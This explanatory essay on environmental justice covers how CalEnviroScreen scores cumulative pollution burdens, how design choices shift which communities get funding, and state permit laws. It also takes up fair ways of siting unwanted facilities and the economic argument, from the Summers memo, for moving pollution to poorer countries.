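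Pollution sources tend to accumulate in the same places. Mohai and Charles Lee found that multiple burdens were most likely to coincide in communities of colour and places where residents spoke little English, according to University of Michigan News' *How new tools are helping officials, communities work toward environmental justice*. Residents there may also already be sicker or poorer, so the same dose harms them more. *Methodological Considerations in Screening for Cumulative Environmental Health Impacts* calls this "double jeopardy" and notes that traditional risk assessment leaves it out.

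### California's formula

The best-known attempt to put a number on the total is CalEnviroScreen, a map that California first published in 2013. The state's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment, OEHHA (2026), released the current version, 5.0, on 1 July 2026. It scores about 9,100 census tracts on 23 indicators, which August, Bangia and colleagues (2026), in *CalEnviroScreen 5.0*, sort into four groups:

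- exposures (eight indicators, including ozone, pesticides, traffic and contaminated drinking water)
- environmental effects (six, including clean-up sites and hazardous waste facilities)
- sensitive populations (asthma, heart attacks, diabetes and low birth weight)
- socioeconomic factors (poverty, unemployment, education, housing costs and limited English).

For each indicator, OEHHA ranks the tracts and gives each one a percentile, the percentage of ranked tracts with lower values. A tract without the hazard gets a zero and stays out of the ranking. OEHHA averages the percentiles within each group. The first two groups form a pollution score, in which environmental effects count half as much as exposures because a contaminated site can be nearby without anyone being exposed to it. The other two groups count equally in a population score. OEHHA divides each score by the highest in the state,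 multiplies it by ten, and then multiplies the two results, so the maximum is 100.

August and colleagues use a tract in Parlier, southeast of Fresno, as an example. Its pesticide use is at the 95th percentile and its drinking water contamination is above the 99th, but it has little traffic (15th percentile).

| Step | Pollution | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Average each group | Exposures 64.57; environmental effects 40.96 | Sensitive populations 88.54; socioeconomic factors 81.27 |
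| Combine the groups | (64.57 + 0.5 × 40.96) ÷ 1.5 = 56.70 | (88.54 + 81.27) ÷ 2 = 84.91 |
| Scale to the state's highest score | 56.70 ÷ 82.39 × 10 = 6.88 | 84.91 ÷ 96.71 × 10 = 8.78 |
| Multiply | 6.88 × 8.78 = 60.41 | |

That score puts the tract in the top 5 percent of the state.

A second tract with the same population score might score 55 for exposures and 58 for environmental effects. Its combined pollution figure would be (55 + 29) ÷ 1.5 = 56.00, so it would rank just below Parlier, at 56.70. If environmental effects counted in full, Parlier would fall to 52.77 and the other tract would rise to 56.50, reversing their order. The order reverses once the weight passes about 0.56. There is a good reason to give environmental effects less weight than exposures, but it doesn't establish that the weight should be 0.5 rather than 0.6.

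The choice to multiply the two scores rather than add them also affects how tracts rank. A tract with 10 for pollution and 4 for population gets 40, while a tract with 7 for each gets 49, although adding the scores would give both 14. August and colleagues defend multiplication with evidence that disadvantage amplifies the harm from pollution. In one study of postmenopausal women, the association between fine particles and heart disease was 50 percent stronger in poorer neighbourhoods. That supports an interaction, but a much weaker one than the formula can produce. If two equally polluted tracts have population scores of 2 and 8, the second gets four times the overall score.

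### Who gets the money

California designates the highest-scoring quarter of tracts as "disadvantaged communities" and reserves a quarter of the money from selling greenhouse gas permits for them. The state last updated the list in 2022. It published a preliminary list using version 5.0 this summer and took comments until 14 August, according to the California State Association of Counties' *CalEPA Releases Preliminary 2026 Disadvantaged Communities Designation for Public Comment* (2026).

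In *Mitigating Allocative Tradeoffs and Harms in an Environmental Justice Data Tool*, Huynh, Chin and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the index to test how much the list depends on choices like the half weight. They tried other plausible designs, varying the health measures, the method of putting indicators on a common scale, and the method of combining them. Across all the designs, 16.1 percent of California's tracts could gain or lose their designation, a large share given that only 25 percent have one. Replacing percentiles with z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a tract is from the average, alone produced a 5.3 percent change in the designated tracts. Their preprint, *Potential for allocative harm in an environmental justice data tool* (2023), gives the details for version 4.0.

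The instability is worst near the funding cutoff, where it does the most damage. A tract at the cutoff, the 75th percentile, could move within a range of 44 percentile ranks depending on the design, compared with 18 for a tract at the 95th percentile. A tract like the one in Parlier would therefore probably qualify under any reasonable version, but one that barely makes the list may qualify only because of the method chosen.

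Huynh and colleagues estimated that designation increased a tract's funding by 104 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 62 to 145 percent. For the 2,007 tracts in this part of the study, which used version 3.0, the increase came to $2.08 billion over four years, or about $1 million per tract. Another 400 tracts that would have qualified under one alternative design missed out on an estimated $632 million.

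Changing the design also moves money between groups. Version 4.0 had three health measures, including low birth weight, which disproportionately affects Black infants. Adding kidney disease or cancer would make medical sense, but it would dilute that measure, and tracts with large Black populations would lose designations. Another of the three, emergency room visits for asthma, undercounts immigrants who rarely use emergency rooms. When Huynh and colleagues used survey data on chronic lung disease instead, more tracts with many foreign-born residents qualified. Version 5.0 has since added diabetes, for good medical reasons, but low birth weight now makes up a quarter of the health component instead of a third, so some Black neighbourhoods may lose money.

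Someone could also choose a design for its political results. Huynh and colleagues searched for the most partisan version they could build and found that a designer could increase designations favouring one party by up to 39 percent, or reduce them by up to 34 percent. They did not claim that anyone had done this.

August and colleagues concede that their simple methods are sensitive to such choices, but say that public input, transparency and reproducibility guard against misuse. Nobody outside the agency could have done the audit without that openness. But a tract one rank below an arbitrary cutoff is still excluded arbitrarily, even if the cutoff is published.

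Huynh and colleagues propose designating any tract that qualifies under at least one of several good model designs. California already did something similar when it honoured designations from both the current and previous versions of its model, which cut the model's sensitivity by 40.7 percent. Adding their alternative as a third would bring the reduction to 71 percent. More tracts would then share the money, although they calculated that one additional model would add only 10 percent more tracts. They also suggest tiered funding, which seems the more direct solution because small errors in rank would then cause only small errors in funding.

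### The federal tools

One of the US government's two screening tools, the EPA's EJScreen, rated environmental hazards one by one and combined each with data on residents' race and income. It was useful for learning about a single hazard in a particular neighbourhood, such as diesel fumes, but it gave no overall total. The designers of Washington State's tool followed California's model instead because they wanted a single combined score, according to *The Washington State Environmental Health Disparities Map*.

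The White House's Climate and Economic Justice Screening Tool, launched in November 2022, identified the communities that counted towards Biden's 40 percent goal. According to *Mapping county-level vulnerability to the energy transition in US fossil fuel communities*, an earlier version had 24 indicators in eight categories, covering matters such as expected climate losses, energy costs, traffic, old housing and nearby hazardous waste. A tract generally qualified if it was at or above the 90th percentile on any one indicator and also had many low-income residents. The tool did not add the indicators up. *The use of public spatial databases in risk analysis* points out that a tract over the threshold for crop losses, building losses, deaths, floods and wildfires got the same label as a tract over just one of them. The tool therefore could not show which of the qualifying tracts were worst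 off.

Some evidence suggests that such labels direct money poorly. *Encoding Justice with Data*, a review of screening indices, cites climate adaptation work by Pollack and colleagues (2025), who found that restricting investment to designated tracts can do worse than targeting risk directly. A tract-wide label misses high-risk households outside the designated tracts and includes low-risk households inside them.

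Unlike EJScreen, the White House tool left out race, because Biden's officials expected courts to strike down a tool that used race to direct federal money. California had dropped race from its own tool years earlier. *Retooling CalEnviroScreen* reports that CalEnviroScreen 1.0 counted the racial make-up of each area and that later versions do not. Race predicted where hazardous waste facilities were even after researchers controlled for income, so an index that used income alone would miss part of the pattern. An index that measures pollution directly misses less, because its waste indicator will already reflect it if a Black neighbourhood has more waste facilities than an equally poor white one. A race-blind index still misses harm that none of its indicators capture, such as the effect of discrimination on health.

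The Trump administration took both federal tools offline in early 2025. Public Environmental Data Partners, a coalition of researchers, archivists and nonprofits, soon put copies online. Residents and state officials can use the copies, but federal agencies have no duty to consult them, and the data will become outdated unless someone outside government updates them.

### When a high total stops a permit

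A screening score has no legal effect by itself, and August and colleagues warn against using CalEnviroScreen to assess a proposed project. The tool compares census tracts at one moment and can't predict how a new plant would affect one of them. A state that wants cumulative burden to affect permits has to pass a separate law requiring a separate analysis.

New Jersey's 2020 law covers eight types of facility, including landfills, scrap yards and major sources of air pollution. It applies in "overburdened communities", which Antzoulis (2026), in *New Jersey Supreme Court to Review NJDEP's Environmental Justice Rules*, defines as census block groups, the subdivisions of a tract, that meet one of three tests:

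- at least 35 percent of households have low incomes
- at least 40 percent of residents belong to a minority or a state-recognised tribe
- at least 40 percent of households have limited English.

None of the tests includes pollution, which is considered at the next stage. The applicant must write an impact statement covering the area's existing environmental and health stressors and those the facility would add, and must hold a public hearing. If a new facility would cause or contribute to cumulative stressors higher than those in other communities, the state must refuse the permit. The exception is a facility that will serve "a compelling public interest in the community where it is to be located" (Justia's *2023 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2023) reproduces the statute). When an existing plant wants to expand or renew a major air permit, the state can impose conditions but cannot refuse,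 so the law leaves existing plants in place.

There is no sign yet that the state has refused a permit under the law. That could mean the law is weak, or that companies no longer propose plants they expect the state to reject.

Scrap recyclers and a construction labour group challenged the rules, and a state appeals court upheld them on 5 January 2026. In July the New Jersey Supreme Court agreed to review four parts of them, which stay in force meanwhile. In one dispute, the challengers say that an industrial block where nobody lives can't be an overburdened community. The state replies that a plant just outside a community's boundary can affect residents as much as one inside it. The same boundary problem distorted the early surveys, and the state has the stronger scientific argument, whether or not the statute's wording supports its position. The other three disputes are about treating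 long-running plants as "new" if they lacked a required approval, a pollution-control standard that ignores cost, and whether the state should have taken public comments before issuing its mapping tool. None of the four concerns the use of race to define overburdened communities.

Other states give cumulative burden varying degrees of force:

- New York's siting law took effect on 30 December 2024. Under review rules in force since 12 June 2026, agencies must consider whether a project may cause or increase a "disproportionate pollution burden" on a disadvantaged community, according to National Law Review's *NY DEC Finalizes SEQRA Regulations to Implement Environmental Justice Siting Law* (2026).
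- Pennsylvania's 2026 policy uses a screening score at or above the 80th percentile to trigger extra public participation, but not refusal, as the National Law Review describes it.
- Virginia's draft guidance, open for comment until 23 October 2026, recommends that developers redesign or move a project, then reduce its effects, and finally compensate for what remains. WVTF reports that none of this is mandatory.

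Minnesota passed a cumulative impacts law in 2023, but its rules are still proposals. They would apply to certain air permits in or within a mile of an environmental justice area in the Twin Cities region, Duluth or Rochester. If a cumulative impacts analysis found a substantial adverse impact, the company would need a "community benefit agreement". Fredrikson (2026) reports that all fourteen speakers at a hearing on 1 September 2026 were residents or representatives of community and environmental groups, and that many feared companies could use these agreements to avoid tougher emission limits. The comment period closed on 21 September, with another week for rebuttals, and the judge's report was due about a month later. Winthrop & Weinstine (2026) expected final rules at the end of the year or in early 2027.

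Minnesota and New Jersey take nearly opposite views of whether a community should be able to accept pollution in return for benefits. The New Jersey appeals court agreed that economic benefits can't justify new pollution in overburdened communities, according to Earthjustice's *Victory*. Business groups can fairly object that this may drive investment away from places that need it. It also stops residents from accepting a plant they want for its jobs. But the people who breathe the fumes often don't get the jobs, and a poor community has little bargaining power. As in the example of the three towns, Minnesota's approach would be easier to defend if the state first set a fixed limit on risk and allowed agreements only on risk below that limit.

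### What a ranking can't tell a regulator

Setting such a limit requires knowing how dangerous a place is, and a percentile doesn't measure that. If every tract in California halved its pesticide use, or every tract doubled it, Parlier would still be at the 95th percentile for pesticides and its overall score would still be 60.41. Parlier's fine-particle level, 10.11 micrograms per cubic metre, is only at the 70th percentile, yet it is about twice the World Health Organization's recommended maximum of 5.

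August and colleagues chose percentiles partly because they trust the order of their data more than the size of the differences. Some indicators are crude, such as the number of waste sites nearby, so this caution is reasonable. They also want high scores to reflect many problems at once rather than one extreme value. But one severe hazard can kill people, and a tract with badly poisoned water and otherwise clean surroundings would get a modest score.

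Whether this matters depends on the decision. A reasonably accurate ranking is enough for officials to divide a fixed sum of money with priority to the worst off. But to guarantee a minimum of safety, they need to know the actual level of harm. New Jersey's test for refusing a permit is also largely comparative, since it depends on whether a community's stressors are higher than those elsewhere. If pollution rose across the whole state, a community could be in more danger without being any worse off relative to others. Minnesota's proposal would do more to address this, because companies required to do a full analysis would also have to model air quality and estimate the health risks from their emissions (National Law Review).

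## Can unwanted facilities be shared out fairly?

Officials can use tools like CalEnviroScreen to see which neighbourhoods are already heavily burdened, but the next landfill or homeless shelter still has to go somewhere, unless people can do without it. In *What's Fairness Got to Do with It?*, Been (1993) noted that activists who demanded "fair" siting were vague about what they meant. She thought the vagueness was wise, because a precise definition might have split their coalition. She distinguished seven possible meanings, which would put facilities in very different places.

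| What "fair" means | What happens on the map |
|---|---|
| Equal division | Every neighbourhood gets the same share of facilities, or the same chance of getting one |
| Compensation | Facilities can go anywhere, but neighbourhoods without one pay those that have one |
| Progressive siting | Richer neighbourhoods get more facilities, or pay more of the compensation |
| Equal vetoes | Each community gets the same number of vetoes to spend on whatever it most wants to avoid |
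| Those who benefit pay | The cost falls on the people whose purchases or decisions made the facility necessary |
| No intentional discrimination | Any pattern is acceptable if nobody chose a site because of race |
| Equal concern | Any pattern is acceptable if officials gave harm to poor neighbourhoods the same weight as harm to rich ones |

The last two meanings could leave the distribution of facilities unchanged. Suppose a plant would put five people at risk in a poor neighbourhood or twenty-five in a rich one. An official who cared equally about all thirty could still choose the poor neighbourhood, and Been accepts that equal concern allows this.

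A seemingly simpler approach is to divide the burden equally among neighbourhoods. If New York City needs shelter for 10,000 homeless people and has 100 neighbourhoods, each could take 100 people. The city can't split a sewage sludge plant, but the neighbourhoods could draw lots for it, each with one chance in 100. Even so, people next door to a shelter bear more of the burden than others in the same neighbourhood. Some neighbourhoods have no suitable land, and others have enough influence over the definition of "suitable" to get their land excluded. Spreading facilities out may also cost more. Been cites a study of hazardous waste treatment around Albany, New York, in which the cheapest combination of sites and routes increased inequity by 110 percent, measured by the highest risk that any neighbourhood faced.

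### New York's fair share rules

New York City wrote a version of equal division into its charter in 1989 called fair share, the principle that no community should host more than its due portion of unwanted facilities. The city comptroller's *Fair Share?* (2023) describes it as a matter of solidarity as well as fairness, since each community has a right to its share of parks and libraries and a duty to help with citywide problems.

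The detailed criteria, in force since 1991, cover facilities that the city runs or pays others to run, such as jails, sanitation garages and most homeless shelters. They don't apply to private, state or federal facilities. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on New York City's Compliance with Fair Share*, only 7,040 of the 32,437 facilities in the city's database in June 2022 were the city's own.

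Each year the city must publish a list of the facilities it plans for the next two years, along with an index of residential beds per thousand people in each district. An agency choosing a site must consider whether similar facilities already crowd the area, whether another would harm the neighbourhood's character, and what the site would cost. If the district's bed ratio is above the city's average and among the twenty highest, the agency must also consider sites in districts with lower ratios.

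After considering all this, the agency can still build in the crowded district. The criteria don't say how much weight fairness should get against cost, and poor districts tend to have cheaper land, much of which the city already owns. Judge Stephen Crane recognised this problem in 1993, in a lawsuit over a garage for city vehicles on two East River piers. He wrote, in a passage that Been quotes, that the criteria would become "illusory" if the city could prefer its own land because it was cheap. But a year later, an appeals court held in *Turtle Bay Ass'n v. Dinkins* that "substantial compliance" was enough. The city had inspected 18 sites, at least nine of them outside the district it chose, and had asked local officials to help search.

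Eddie Bautista, an environmental justice advocate, told Gotham Gazette that a public-interest law group had used the criteria to help block two sludge plants. He still thought the criteria were too superficial to change where facilities generally go.

The comptroller's audit supports him. Agencies submitted 230 sitings between fiscal years 2018 and 2022, and only 60 of them needed the City Planning Commission's approval. Nobody outside the agencies reviewed the other 170, nearly all of which were homeless shelters. Sixty-seven of those were in districts that already had a high ratio of beds, and only one of the 67 proposals assessed the effect on the neighbourhood. The auditors examined 28 proposals in detail, 18 of them for crowded districts. In seven of the 18, the agency named no alternative site, and in the other eleven it named alternatives but rejected them. One Bronx district ended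 up with 24 shelters. Throughout the period, the city used bed ratios it had calculated in 2015. According to a New York City Council report, agencies also avoided the process altogether by using emergency procurement, and they faced no consequence for an unfair siting.

The comptroller found that some districts had 100 times as many shelter beds as others and that four had none. Waste transfer sites, where trucks unload rubbish for shipment elsewhere, were more likely to be in poorer areas. Fire stations, police stations and childcare centres were spread fairly evenly. These findings don't show how facilities would have been distributed without the rules. An uneven distribution of shelters may be partly justified, because a shelter near a homeless family's old home lets the children stay at their school. But the rules required agencies to make that case in public, which they often didn't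 do, and a similar case is much harder to make for a waste transfer station.

In 2018 the city's Local Law 152 reduced the capacity that waste transfer stations could use in four overburdened districts, by half in North Brooklyn and by a third in the South Bronx and southeast Queens. A cap works better than a duty to consider fairness, because an agency can't decide that cost matters more. However, it reduces truck traffic only if the stations were using the capacity they lost, and in that case the waste has to pass through another neighbourhood.

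The broader rules are still weak. At a hearing in April 2025, Carl Weisbrod, a member of a commission revising the charter, said that Fair Share had not lived up to expectations, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Improving the Fair Share process for facility siting and housing* (2025). Howard Slatkin, a witness, warned against relying on formulas. Jessica Katz, another witness, said that using a disclosure rule to make decisions could discriminate against legally protected groups, for instance when the city sites supportive housing. That is a good reason to treat waste and shelters differently, since a limit on homes for people with mental illness, unlike a limit on tons of rubbish, treats people as pollution. In November 2025 voters approved faster reviews for affordable housing in the twelve districts that build the least of it, but the vote did not change the fair share criteria.

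### Points, lotteries and auctions

Wenz's points scheme would replace consideration with quotas. Every community would have to earn a set number of points by accepting facilities, and the most unwelcome facilities would earn the most points. His principle that burdens should match benefits implies larger quotas for richer communities. Been describes a similar proposal by a professor named Popper, in which communities could also trade facilities. An agency couldn't ignore a quota, but somebody would have to decide how many halfway houses equal an incinerator. The answer can be crude, as in New York's bed index, which counts a prison bed and a nursing home bed as the same burden.

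Lotteries avoid that comparison, but they can place several facilities in the same town. If five towns draw lots separately for each of five facilities, the chance that every town gets exactly one is 5!/5⁵, or just under 4 percent. Officials can prevent this clustering by leaving past hosts out of later draws. They would still have to restrict each draw to safe sites, which reopens the argument about which sites are suitable.

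In a reverse auction, an agency offers money to any town that will take a facility and raises the offer until one accepts. Suppose a waste plant would be equally dangerous in any of four towns of 1,000 households each, and every household would accept it for a tenth of its annual income.

| Town | Income per household | Lowest payment the town would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | $150,000 | $15 million |
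| Birch | $90,000 | $9 million |
| Cedar | $50,000 | $5 million |
| Dale | $30,000 | $3 million |

The rising offer reaches Dale's price first. If the other three towns split the $3 million equally, each Alder household pays $1,000 to avoid a plant it would have wanted $15,000 to accept. Dale agreed only because it is poor, and on these assumptions the poorest town will always get the plant. If Dale had known Cedar's price, it could have waited and got almost $5 million. A town with little information or bargaining experience is more likely to settle early.

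Suppose the agency offered $15 million from the start. All four towns would be willing, and the agency could choose the safest site or draw lots. If Dale still got the plant and the others shared the bill in proportion to income, Alder would pay about $7.8 million, Birch $4.7 million and Cedar $2.6 million. Each would pay less than it would have demanded to host the plant. In this example, at least, the towns can afford a price set by what a rich town would pay to keep the facility out. But Been points out that in practice a rich town will understate that amount unless it faces a real threat of getting the facility.

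She also describes an auction without money, based on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's work on equality. In her example, five communities get ten veto chips each and face fifteen facilities, ranging from a home for juvenile delinquents to a radioactive waste dump. The community that bids the most chips against the first facility, say four, is exempt from it and has six left for the other fourteen. Bidding continues until nobody wants to bid any more chips, and the remaining communities draw lots. Alder and Dale would bid as equals in this auction. But officials would have to predict which facilities would be built years ahead, and a community that drew a prison the state never built would get a windfall.

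### Paying for consent

Massachusetts's 1980 siting act required the developer of a hazardous waste plant to negotiate an agreement with the host town, and sent deadlocks to arbitration. According to Been, the town's negotiators had to include its chief executive, its fire chief, the heads of its health, conservation and planning boards, and some residents. Developers proposed several plants in the following years but built none.

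Been's objections to compensation suggest why such negotiations fail. Regulators who believe that a licensed plant is safe see little to compensate, while some residents think no amount of money could make up for the risk or oppose the plant on principle. People can also disagree about who should get the money, because tenants live with the danger but landlords can say they have already borne the loss through lower rents. Some companies have offered to pay residents directly. Modern Landfill offered every citizen of Lewiston, New York, $960 a year for twenty years in return for permission to expand. Several studies Been cites found that communities cared more about being able to monitor a site than about compensation, so developers may be offering the wrong thing.

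Offering money can even reduce support. In the early 1990s, when Switzerland was looking for a place to bury nuclear waste, Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked residents whether they would accept a repository in their community (*The Cost of Price Incentives*, 1997). Marginal Revolution's *When are people OK with nuclear waste?* (2013) reports that about half said yes, although they generally thought the site could be dangerous and would lower the value of their homes. When the researchers repeated the question with an offer of yearly payments, acceptance fell from 50.8 to 24.6 percent among 305 residents, and from 41.0 to 27.4 percent among 206 in a second survey, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013). The offers went as high as $8,700 per person, but the amount made no difference.

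Frey and Oberholzer-Gee attribute the drop to payment "crowding out" civic duty. In their view, people who would have accepted the waste because it had to go somewhere began to think of it as a bad deal. The drop is too large to be chance, but other explanations are possible. A large offer may have made the repository seem more dangerous. Some residents may have refused in the hope of getting more, but then the larger offers should have won more of them over. The residents were also answering a survey, and people may answer differently when a real payment depends on it.

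Evidence from other settings is mixed. *Motivation Crowding Theory* (Frey and Jegen, 2000) reviewed laboratory and other studies and found "compelling empirical evidence" that payments can weaken people's own motivation and, under other conditions, strengthen it. But in some trials rewards increased blood donations, the example that first inspired the theory. The Swiss survey is therefore good evidence that compensation can backfire, though only weak evidence that it usually will.

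Nidwalden, the canton where the 305 residents lived, voted against the repository in 1995 and again in 2002. Finland had more success with a law that lets a municipality veto a nuclear facility. In January 2000 the council of Eurajoki voted 20 to 7 to accept a repository for spent nuclear fuel, which the waste company Posiva has since excavated. Eurajoki already had nuclear reactors, which brought jobs and taxes. Been notes that places where many people work in an industry tend to accept its waste more readily, so it may be hard to get similar consent from a place that has gained nothing from nuclear power.

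Both cases also depend on who counts as the community. If a whole canton votes, people far from the site can overrule those beside it, but a vote held only in the nearest village leaves out people along the transport route.

### Is compensation respect or pressure?

People who favour compensation say that a town can judge its own interests, and that forbidding it to take the money is condescending. Society already lets people take dangerous jobs for higher pay. Robert Bullard, whom Been quotes, considers it wrong to pay poorer people to accept risks that "others can afford to escape". Opponents can also point out that society does not let poor people sell their kidneys. Neither comparison settles the matter, because people disagree about which one is closer to living beside a waste plant.

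In the example of the four towns, much of the objection seems to be to the low price. At $3 million, Dale accepts a risk that no richer town would take for that amount. At $15 million, even Alder would take it, so Dale's agreement no longer depends on its poverty. A high price doesn't make up for missing information or for the fact that future residents can't consent. But spreading payments over the life of the hazard would at least give those residents some of the money.

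### Do people who share a hazard demand less of it?

Solidarity is an attractive reason for spreading facilities around, but spreading them can damage more places. Suppose the first truck depot does 10 points of harm to a neighbourhood and each additional one does 4. Four depots in one neighbourhood then do 22 points of harm, while one in each of four neighbourhoods does 40 in total. If each additional depot instead does more harm than the last, say 10, 15, 20 and 25 points, concentrating them does 70 points and spreading them still does 40. Vicki Been thought that the first pattern might be correct but that researchers had not yet established it. Noise and a bad reputation probably follow the first pattern, and pollutants that become dangerous above a certain dose follow the second. Even when concentrating facilities does the least total harm, one neighbourhood bears all of it, so spreading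 them can still be fairer.

Some advocates also expect that spreading facilities out will reduce the problems that make them necessary. F.A.O. Schwarz Jr., who served on the commission that drafted New York's fair share rules, hoped that putting shelters in neighbourhoods that had none would lead residents to support programmes against the causes of homelessness. Soon after the city adopted the rules, Mayor David Dinkins proposed replacing its large shelters with 24 smaller ones throughout the city. The chosen neighbourhoods objected so strongly that he backed down and appointed a panel, which recommended that the city stop providing shelters itself and leave the job to nonprofit agencies, partly because they would have more freedom in choosing sites. At least at first, then, having to share led residents to oppose shelters near them, which did not reduce homelessness.

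The argument is stronger for waste, because people can buy less of whatever produces it. But even if landfills are spread evenly, only a few consumers will live next to one, and everyone else can go on buying as before. Charging manufacturers for the harm their waste does would raise prices for every customer. Been therefore considers compensation a better way than dispersal to make consumers face the consequences of what they buy, although many of the activists who most want this reject compensation as immoral. Dispersal also gives rich people a reason to move away from the sites or, as Been warned, to send the waste to poorer countries.

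## Is it efficient to put pollution where wages are low?

Some economists think the world would gain if rich countries sent more of their pollution to poorer ones. The best-known statement of this view is a memo that Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, signed on 12 December 1991. In *The Lawrence Summers Memo* (Summers, 1991), he asked colleagues whether the Bank should be encouraging "MORE migration of the dirty industries" to less developed countries, and gave three reasons for doing so.

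The memo's first argument was that if the cost of illness and early death is the earnings people lose, it is lowest where wages are lowest. The memo called the logic of dumping toxic waste there "impeccable". The second argument was that the first units of pollution probably do little harm and later ones do more, so thinly populated African countries were "vastly UNDER-polluted" compared with Los Angeles or Mexico City. The third was that people want a clean environment more as they grow richer. According to the memo, a one-in-a-million change in the odds of prostate cancer worries people more in a country where men live long enough to get it than in one where 200 of every 1,000 children die before they are five.

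The second reason does not depend on poverty. It would support moving smog from Los Angeles to rural Canada as well as to Africa, and it counts against moving smog to Mexico City, which the first reason would favour because wages are lower there.

The memo leaked early in 1992. Green Left's *World Bank official* noted that the timing made it especially embarrassing, because the Bank was to play a large part in a United Nations environment conference in Brazil a few months later. Korten (1992), a critic of the Bank, reported that The Economist partly agreed with Summers.

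Summers had not written it. Lant Pritchett, a young economist on his staff, told Harvard Magazine that he had drafted a seven-page critique of a Bank report, which claimed that free trade would necessarily help the environment in developing countries. He says he added the pollution passage as an "ironic aside", arguing that if dumping on poor countries really made the world better off, the Bank ought to endorse it. He says someone then cut the passage out of context, put it under the memo's heading and leaked it as though it were a proposal. Pritchett has an obvious interest in this version, but the leaked page's subject line, "GEP", matches the initials of the report he says he was reviewing, *Global Economic Prospects*. Summers took responsibility, and in 1998 he called the basic sentiment "obviously all wrong".

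The aside works as irony only because its reasoning is standard economics. According to its last lines, objections based on rights or morality would work about as well against every other Bank proposal to free up trade. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to identify which step in the reasoning is wrong.

### The argument in steps

Lost earnings are a poor measure of harm, since they would make a pensioner's death cost nothing. Economists now mostly use willingness to pay, meaning the most that people would give up to avoid a harm, or the closely related sum they would accept to put up with it. With that change, the argument runs:

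1. The cost of pollution is what the people exposed to it would pay to avoid it, or would accept to live with it.
2. People in poor countries would accept less to live with a given amount of pollution than people in rich countries would pay to be rid of it.
3. A payment between those two sums would therefore leave both sides better off by their own valuation.
4. A change that leaves both sides better off by their own valuation is an improvement, and the World Bank should encourage improvements.
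5. The World Bank should therefore encourage polluting industries to move to poor countries.

Suppose a plant gives each of its 100,000 neighbours an extra 1-in-100,000 chance of dying each year, so it kills one of them a year on average. In a rich city, each neighbour would pay $100 a year to avoid the risk, or $10 million in all. Economists call that total the value of a statistical life, meaning the amount a group would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one death. In a city with a tenth of the income, each neighbour would accept the same risk for $10 a year, so the value of a statistical life is $1 million. If the plant moves there and the rich city pays the poor city $4 million a year, the rich city gains $6 million and the poor city gains $3 million, but the plant still kills one person a year on average.

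In *Pollution Transfers and School Vouchers* (2006), the philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson treat this as ordinary welfare economics, which judges policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences. They accept that inequality between countries creates room for such trades. With the payment, the move is a Pareto improvement, which means that somebody gains and nobody loses. Without it, the rich city gains $10 million and the poor city loses $1 million, which is only a *potential* Pareto improvement because the winners could compensate the losers but don't. Both pass a standard cost-benefit test, since each has a net gain of $9 million.

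Step 3 therefore supports only trades in which somebody actually pays. The memo refers to "trade" in pollution, which suggests payment, but also to "dumping". It contains nothing about who should receive the money.

### Who is paid, and what do they know?

Even a generous payment may not reach the people who bear the risk. If the $4 million goes to a national treasury that spends it in the capital, the country may gain overall while the plant's 100,000 neighbours lose. A Colorado company once offered the president of Sierra Leone up to $25 million to take toxic waste. The president's acceptance would not have shown how much compensation the people beside the dump thought the risk required.

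When the payment is a wage, it at least reaches the workers who are exposed, but they may not know the risk they are accepting. Amatex, a Pennsylvania asbestos company, closed its American plants and opened two in Mexico, just across the border. It paid its Mexican workers the minimum wage, gave them no respirators, and did not tell them about the danger. Asbestos waste also lay along the road where children walked to school, and they had not accepted the risk in exchange for a wage.

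Hausman and McPherson (2009) explain in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* that ignorance matters because people with false beliefs can prefer what is worse for them, so satisfying preferences is not the same as making people better off. They argue that preferences are still good evidence of welfare when people are pursuing their own interests and judge them reasonably well. It is fair to assume this of someone buying shoes, but not of a worker breathing a fibre that may cause cancer decades later.

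### Does willingness to pay measure harm or wealth?

Suppose everyone in both cities is perfectly informed. The poor city's $1 million is still a strange measure of a death, because it depends on how much money its residents have. Analysts without a local survey often build this in directly, by adjusting a rich country's figure for income:

value in poor country = value in rich country × (poor income ÷ rich income)^*e*

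The exponent *e* is the income elasticity, or how quickly willingness to pay rises with income. If income is a tenth as high, a value of $10 million becomes $1 million with an elasticity of 1, about $3.2 million with 0.5, and about $320,000 with 1.5. The memo's third reason was, in effect, that this exponent is high for clean air.

Valuing lives this way can have ugly results. If the plant had worse equipment after the move and killed nine people a year instead of one, the harm would come to $9 million. That is less than the $10 million in the rich city, so the move would still count as a gain.

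An extra dollar also benefits a poor person more than a rich one. A common assumption is that a dollar's value to a person is inversely proportional to their income, which makes it worth ten times as much in the poor city. The table shows the gains in millions of dollars, first unweighted and then with the poor city's gains multiplied by ten.

| | Rich city | Poor city | Total, unweighted | Total, weighted |
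|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant moves, poor city gets $4 million | +6 | +3 | +9 | +36 |
| Plant moves, poor city gets nothing | +10 | −1 | +9 | 0 |

After weighting, moving pollution without compensation achieves nothing, while moving it with compensation looks even better than before. The objection to using willingness to pay is therefore much stronger against dumping than against paid trade.

It doesn't follow that every country should use the same value. US agencies generally apply one figure to all Americans, rich or poor, and using one figure for both cities would remove any gain from moving the plant. But a poor city that had to spend up to $10 million to prevent one death from pollution would have less left for vaccines and clean water, which might prevent many more deaths. A low figure is therefore a sensible guide to how a poor city should spend its own money, though a bad reason for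 somebody else to endanger its residents.

### Would refusing the trade hurt the poor?

Defenders of the memo have a good point about those vaccines. The economists Johnson, Pecquet and Taylor (2007) searched dozens of websites for a defence of Summers, found none, and wrote one, *Potential gains from trade in dirty industries*. They argue from comparative advantage, the principle that countries gain by exporting the goods they can produce while giving up the least of other things. Someone close to starving may reasonably take a job that pays more and pollutes their lungs, and it is a mistake to assume that a poor person must see that choice as a rich person does. The economists point out that the leading causes of death in developing countries were malnutrition, dirty water and poor sanitation.

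Suppose the poor city in the example spent its $4 million on clean water and prevented one death for every $100,000. It would save 40 people a year and lose one to the plant. Banning the trade would therefore result in 39 more deaths a year, and would be hard to defend to the families of those who died.

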